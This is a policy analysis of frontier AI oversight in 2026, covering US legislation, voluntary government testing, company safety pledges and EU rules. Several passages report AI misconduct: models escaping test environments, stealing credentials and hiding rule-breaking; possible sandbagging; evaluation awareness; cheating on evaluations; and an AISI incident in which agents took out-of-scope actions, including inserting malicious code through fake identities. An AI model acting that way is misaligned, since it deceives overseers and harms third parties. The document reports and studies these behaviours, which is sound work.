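Companies worry that a government database would expose their trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues share this concern, citing the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, which affected 22.1 million records. They propose collecting less information, leaving out the locations of clusters and any description detailed enough to copy a model. Commerce would have collected much more sensitive information and relied on the act's confidentiality rules. Those rules stop officials from publishing secrets but don't protect the data from theft, and Commerce was still asking for advice on how to store it.

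Thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. McKernon and colleagues cite research suggesting that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in September 2024 would take only 1.3 to 1.6 × 10^25 two years later. Heron could then be more capable than the models the threshold was meant to catch and still fall below it. McKernon and colleagues propose updating the numbers, using several measures at once and eventually replacing them with tests of capability. Commerce could also have revised its thresholds, but it expected revisions to limit the number of companies covered, which suggests it expected to raise them.

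The objection about staff is harder to answer. Commerce could easily have filed the notices, at most 60 a year from 15 companies, but its staff would also have had to judge whether the security measures were adequate and the red-team tests any good. McKernon and colleagues argue that a government acquires people who can do this by running a registry. That works only if the government hires them and they use the information they receive. New York's consumer department, for example, had a workbook for checking hiring audits but didn't use it.

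Some opponents fear that a registry would lead to heavier regulation. The authors deny that this is their purpose, but they say a registry could support licensing, restricted access and mandatory off-switches.

### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has not replaced the revoked duty with a law. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, a report of a 1 December debate, Keith (2026) describes states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

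The federal government relies on cooperation, including testing agreements with developers and a voluntary White House accord signed in September. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, also invites developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. The final version cut the access period from up to 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order explicitly rules out licensing or approval before release.

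The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two financial tests that cover the previous three years. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

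Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it in-house. Licensed private organisations would assess whether very large developers had reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level, meaning one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, although the halving described above is a reason to do so.

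The bill would also bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its supporters want a single set of national rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the December panel that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

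Earlier attempts to override state AI laws produced no statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no such power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one before any court ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

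Political pressure can help defeat a state bill without a federal statute. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it failed in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may not have been the only reason.

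On 19 November Trahan proposed to turn the FRONTIER Act's restriction on states into a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would stay in force. This could be difficult to apply, because if a state set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than the federal law but covered fewer companies, a court would have to decide which law was more protective. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Politico has reported that Trahan's version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models, and that she may proceed without Obernolte.

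The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House on their own, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

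## Voluntary testing by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models before release. Neither is a regulator, and no law requires developers to allow this testing. AISI is a government body that began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

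According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, developers' own tests follow no common standard, and only governments can run tests on national security matters, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a tester judging whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a chemical weapon has to know which details are both correct and hard to find.

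### The agreements

Before the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to give AISI access to their latest models before release. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes this promise as one of several voluntary commitments. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that AISI has since reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

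CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes three more, announced on 5 May 2026, that allow officials to test models before and after release, including in classified settings.

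Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. AISI can also switch off a developer's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Testing the public version of a model shows how well its filters work, while testing it without them shows what it could do for someone who got past the filters or stole the model.

How long the testers have depends on how deep they go. In October 2024 AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out three tiers, which it called a work in progress:

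| Tier | Method | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated questions and tasks | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| 2 | Manual attempts to draw out abilities, with some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| 3 | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier leads to tests in the next, so a developer that gives AISI a model ten days before launch leaves time for the first tier and perhaps the second. Some problems take longer to appear. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour of one of its 2026 models emerged only during later, monitored use inside the company.

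The institutes publish only some of their results. AISI says it can't release them all because they often contain sensitive material, and that its tests are not "government safety certificates". Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations of named models, while AISI had reported on 22 others anonymously. Testers had got around the safeguards of every model. Readers could tell that the problem was industry-wide, but not which company's model was weakest. AISI has published more reports on named models in 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, but NIST's announcement gives no results.

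### From access to report: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because of the model's large increase in capabilities, Anthropic decided not to release it generally and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. AISI had early access, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes, and published its findings within a week of the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers only one threat, an attacker directing the model to break into computer systems.

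AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. The challenges come in four levels of difficulty. At the two harder levels, AISI ran each model five times on average, with up to 50 million tokens per run. No model could complete any expert-level challenge before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

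These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network, or "cyber range", called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It completed the whole attack in three of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

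Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the range's office network, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

AISI's test ranges had no staff or software defending them, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. CEPA's article describes the same evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, which goes well beyond what AISI found.

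The success rate is also uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent.

The report ended by advising organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs. AISI neither approved nor rejected Anthropic's plans for the model, and had no power to do either.

The results were soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

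### What AISI added to Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview covers far more subjects than AISI's short April report. According to hugobowne's summary in *Overview*, the card describes how earlier versions of the model escaped from test environments, stole login credentials and hid their rule-breaking. AISI's report covers none of this, so the government could learn more about the model's conduct from the card.

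AISI's most useful addition on hacking ability was a comparison with other companies' models. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on The Last Ones as many times as Mythos Preview, with the same token limit, and also tested older models from both companies. The comparison came from testers with no product to sell, and it let officials see roughly how many steps Mythos Preview was ahead of its rivals.

The range showed the limits of the model's ability better than a standard benchmark did. According to the same summary, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Cybench therefore can't show whether a later model is better, but the range can, because Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps.

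AISI also plotted progress against tokens used and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. Officials can therefore treat the result as a minimum, since an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

Such tests also help a government estimate how soon dangerous abilities will spread. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the institutes can test one without an agreement, though usually only after release. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

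### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

Success in a test is easier to interpret than failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much. Suppose AISI tests Heron, the model from the earlier example, and it fails every hacking task. An official would need several assumptions to conclude that Heron is safe to release. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets them out.

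The first assumption is that the testers considered every way Heron could cause serious harm. If they tested only hacking and biology, the result is no evidence about other harms, such as large-scale fraud. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could justify this assumption for misuse if they can anticipate whatever a malicious person would think of, which is hard if that person works for a hostile state. The assumption is much harder to justify for a model acting on its own, because the model might find a route to harm that no human had noticed.

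Testers can't let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. Failing a proxy task is reassuring only if the model would also fail at the real attack. The Cooling Tower test didn't meet this condition in April, because Mythos Preview failed in the office network and never reached the industrial part. An attacker who already had access to the control systems could have skipped the stage that stopped the model.

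The testers must also have drawn out everything the model can do. Heron might fail because of a poor prompt, missing tools or a small budget. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, when the risk is misuse, testers can allow for this by having more access than the public, such as a version without safety training that they can retrain. The agreements with AISI and CAISI provide some of this access by letting testers work with safeguards off. But AISI wrote in 2024 that it was still far from being able to claim that it reached the limit of what a well-motivated person could get from a model.

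A model might also underperform deliberately, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way currently to rule this out when the worry is a model acting on its own. The problem is more pressing because there is evidence that models can tell where they are. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite countermeasures. Cheating can also make scores too high, and in July AISI found that models had cheated in all its evaluations of cyber abilities.

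Developers also use tests to predict what their next models will do. They test for abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to pause when they find these early warning signs. This works only if the gap between the warning signs and the dangerous abilities is long enough to run a test in. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can predict the length of that gap, or be sure there will be one.

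They propose that developers publish their assumptions and the justification for each, that outside experts review them, and that regulators halt development of a high-risk system if the justification is inadequate. By their own account, many of these assumptions can't be justified well today, so a strict version of the rule would stop work on any high-risk system now. People who consider the danger remote will object to that. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the halt, because officials could see which conclusions a test supports. AISI's report on Mythos Preview already includes some of this information, such as the lack of defenders and the limit on tokens.

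### Costs and the incident of July 2026

Thorough tests take a lot of computing. Ten full attempts at the cyber range The Last Ones can use a billion tokens for one model. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's advice that officials should always read a result alongside its computing budget, because tests with smaller budgets can miss abilities that larger ones would reveal.

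The tests can also endanger people outside them. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models in late July, with open internet access and the developers' classifiers turned off. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Mythos 5 went out of scope in about a fifth of its 43 runs, although most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

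In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI attributes their behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. Errors in the instructions sometimes made the task appear impossible by the intended route, but some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools but had not told them what they were forbidden to do with it. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

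The out-of-scope actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of the 28th. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation and has promised to introduce it, along with tighter control of internet access. It also said it intends to have METR carry out an independent review.

The incident weakens the case that a government institute will necessarily test models safely, though OpenAI and Anthropic had similar breaches in their own evaluations. It also gave officials evidence that no planned test had produced. In September AISI ran a follow-up simulation and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models.

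### Access without legal powers

By May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute had identified weaknesses in the voluntary arrangement. It cited press reports that three of the four leading developers had not given AISI the access it had requested before releasing their latest models. When developers did give access, testers could usually only send the model prompts through an online interface, and couldn't examine the training data. The institute also warned that a developer could change a model after the test, which it called a "bait-and-switch".

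Its main objection was that AISI could not stop a release or attach conditions to it, whatever it found. The institute compared this to testing a drug by standards set by the manufacturer, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It wanted a law giving AISI and other regulators access to models and their training data, and the power to block unsafe products. It acknowledged that this would be expensive, since established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year.

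Two years later the institute still held this view. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises its July report, which praised AISI's technical ability but called for a separate regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene after harm. Ritchie also argues, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a serious risk but can't force it to.

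Defenders of the voluntary approach point to its results. CEPA's article credits AISI's success to political support, funding and staff hired from Google DeepMind and other laboratories, which helped companies trust it. It says AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. The author is a Google Public Policy Fellow, and Google is one of the companies AISI tests. Even so, the GPT-5 case is a good example of a test changing a product without a legal order. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) considers AISI's technical credibility more useful for governing frontier models than competition is.

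AISI's candour about its own incident also counts in its favour. It published an account within days, naming the models and admitting its mistakes.

AISI's access to models has been mixed. In late 2024, AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so access had improved since the complaints that May. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports.

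Less than two months later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says that similar US organisations got access and that Anthropic had never before excluded AISI from pre-release testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in government. The launch came about a month after AISI disclosed the incident with Mythos 5, but the timing alone doesn't show a connection.

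This refusal strongly supports the critics' point about goodwill, since Anthropic had been one of AISI's closest partners. The evidence on blocking releases is weaker. OpenAI chose to fix the GPT-5 vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview when AISI published its report, so neither case shows what a developer would do if AISI objected to a release the company wanted.

Even a British law might not have secured access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, according to the University of Surrey. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls on 1 July. If such controls applied to AISI, a British order to hand over a model would conflict with an American ban on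 exporting it. The Surrey researchers therefore recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports a similar warning from a House of Commons committee about relying on allies.

The critics can demand a power to block releases without contradicting their view that current tests can't establish safety, because a regulator could act on bad results without treating good ones as proof. If Heron, with its safeguards on, gave a tester working instructions for a weapon, that would be enough reason to delay its release. The EU's AI Office already has legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. Narayan has not ruled out legislation in Britain, but the government has not committed to it. As eWeek points out, any such law would have to settle whether the duty covers only the underlying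 model or also an agent with tools and internet access, which let the models in AISI's July tests reach real people.

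## Company pledges and published safety documents

Besides their testing agreements with government institutes, developers have made joint public promises. They publish safety documents partly to show that they are keeping those promises. The White House obtained one set in 2023, the British and South Korean governments obtained another at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the White House obtained a third in 2026.

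### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight promises:

- to red-team their models
- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
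- to protect model weights
- to reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- to mark AI-generated audio and images
- to publish what their models can and can't do
- to research risks to society
- to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 and its rivals were exempt. The companies intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on the same issues came into force. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to tell the public anything.

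Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set the level at which the company would consider risks intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The commitments included no arrangement for checking compliance, and each company had to explain how, if at all, outsiders would be involved.

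The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. But Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

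President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which sets out four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

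The accord therefore goes further than the earlier promises by requiring an outside check, but each company chooses its own auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement creates no common, government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The auditor's report goes to the company's board, so officials may never see it. The accord also creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding", as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

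The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, commissioned a report on AI risks at its first meeting in October and assigned an official to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

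The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, the most relevant criterion for regulators. Both earned it through their testing agreements with the US institute now called CAISI. The other fourteen companies may also have shared such information, but they had published no evidence of it.

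Some of the averages are misleading. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated content, their best result, because those that made no audio or image models got full marks. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, but the paper gives their average score as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero in the paper's summary but full marks in the results table. Both figures are low, though companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret.

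### What one point means

One of the 30 questions is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic earned the point because its published safety policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. The researchers could not find out how many people worked on it or whether it would catch anyone.

Another question is whether the company gives access to the weights only to people who need it for their jobs. Anthropic scored zero because its policy described access controls without specifying that they covered the weights, though it may well have restricted access to them.

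Suppose that Marlow, the invented company, says on its website that it runs an insider threat programme, but the programme is an email inbox that nobody reads. Marlow would earn the point, while a rival with a large, effective programme that it never mentions would score zero. Adding up 30 such points doesn't solve the problem, because every one depends on the company's own account.

The scorers rejected documents that failed to support a claim. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not say they covered its AI systems, so it got no point. The scorers also gave credit for a helpful step even when other conduct contradicted it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents abuse from being detected.

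### Three years of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than the White House promises. It asks 100 questions about how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe all three editions:

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of information |
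|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the researchers found |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports, and the researchers' own searches for six companies |

The method changed each time, so the rise and fall in scores doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more open and then more secretive. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions per company. For 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some of the fall from 58 to 41 therefore reflects these changes.

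Some companies, however, became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, large drops even allowing for the new questions.

Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. Legal thresholds depend on compute, so an official who relied on published documents often couldn't tell which models were above the threshold. Companies were more willing to publish safety test results, but usually without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

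The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is good evidence that companies will disclose some information when asked, even without a law. But a high score means only that a company is open, so IBM's 95 in 2025 is little evidence of whether its models are safe. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much work a company put into answering.

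### Grading the quality of safety work

The AI Safety Index tries to judge how good a company's safety work is. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The Future of Life Institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The final grade is the average of their scores.

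Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Unlike a yes-or-no question, expert grading allows a lower score for a framework whose thresholds are too vague to test or one that lets executives overrule the safety team. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. The graders still rely mostly on what companies publish or write in the survey.

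Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, and all four are among the bottom five. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download, objected that the institute's framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That may explain some of its low grades, but the institute also found that Mistral lacked the full safety framework it had promised at Seoul.

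### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card and published a six-page card three weeks later, on 16 April. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental" and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. Google said it had tested the model for safety before release.

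That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. Both positions were possible because the Seoul commitments included transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results. The White House commitments required reports on significant public releases, so a company could argue that an experimental release didn't count.

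The transparency index is stricter. Its question on risk tests is whether the developer discloses the results at the same time as the release, so a card published three weeks later does not qualify. A rule with the same wording would have settled the argument and given officials the results in time to influence how people first used the model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

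Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Its new policy replaces the promise with published roadmaps for safety work and regular reports on risk.

The argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. The new condition also weakens the promise most in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had a "significant lead".

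The reviewers for the AI Safety Index asked Anthropic to reverse the change. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar promises. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

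Officials could see what Anthropic had changed because the company published both versions of its policy, but they had no power to enforce the old one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he committed Anthropic in the essay to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same.

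Unlike testers who get a model shortly before release, embedded evaluators would work inside the company and could follow a model through training and internal use. They might therefore notice problems in models the company never releases.

By 19 November, OpenAI had announced its first arrangements for what the newsletter writer Zvi called "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195*. Zvi was still cautious in December, writing in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of them. He also reported that Amodei had published a second essay, which proposed five elements for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

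OpenAI acted on its pledge within about ten weeks, which is quick compared with the Seoul frameworks. How much the public or a regulator will learn depends on the evaluators' contracts. For example, an evaluator inside Marlow might find that Heron's successor has been breaking into other companies' systems during training. If her contract lets her report only to Marlow, the company can fix the problem, but officials will hear about it only if Marlow chooses to tell them or a law requires it to. If she can publish her findings or take them to a regulator, Marlow no longer controls who learns about them.

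The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 recommends that countries coordinate verification so that outsiders can check companies' safety commitments, compare them and track them over time. None of the three sets of pledges provides for this.

### Whether pledges lead to laws or delay them

Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that the pledges let companies and governments try out a practice before it becomes compulsory. Some evidence supports this. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both call for safety frameworks much like those that companies promised at Seoul. By then legislators had examples to work from, and large developers could hardly claim that writing a framework was impossible. Wan and colleagues say that the 2023 transparency index contributed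 to the EU's transparency requirements for general-purpose models. The 2026 accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law.

Critics argue that a pledge makes a law seem less urgent. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the AI Safety Index that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it with anything durable. Congress still has not passed the kind of regulation that the 2023 commitments were supposed to precede. Trump signed the 2026 accord while opposing binding AI rules, and The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, presented the accord as a way to avoid heavy regulation.

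This sequence does not prove that the pledges caused the delay, because the filibuster, the president's veto and the dispute over state laws would hold up a federal bill even without them. The states also went ahead with their own laws, although most of the companies concerned had already made promises to the White House. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that pledges influence what a law says once a legislature has decided to act but do little to bring about that decision.

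The next Congress will provide a better test of the accord. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract large majorities in both parties. The accord will have helped prepare the way for a law if its signatories support a bill that makes its controls compulsory, but its critics will have a much stronger case if the signatories cite it as a reason to oppose one. The signatories' lobbying will be better evidence than their statements, because the AI Safety Index found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' positions on legislation.

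## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The promises companies made at Seoul have legal counterparts in the EU's AI Act, which places duties on providers, the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026.

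### Duties for every model and extra duties for the largest

The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation of how it built and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office on request
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do
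- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The public sees only the training summary. The AI Office sees the technical documentation only if it asks, so for most models it initially has little more information than the public.

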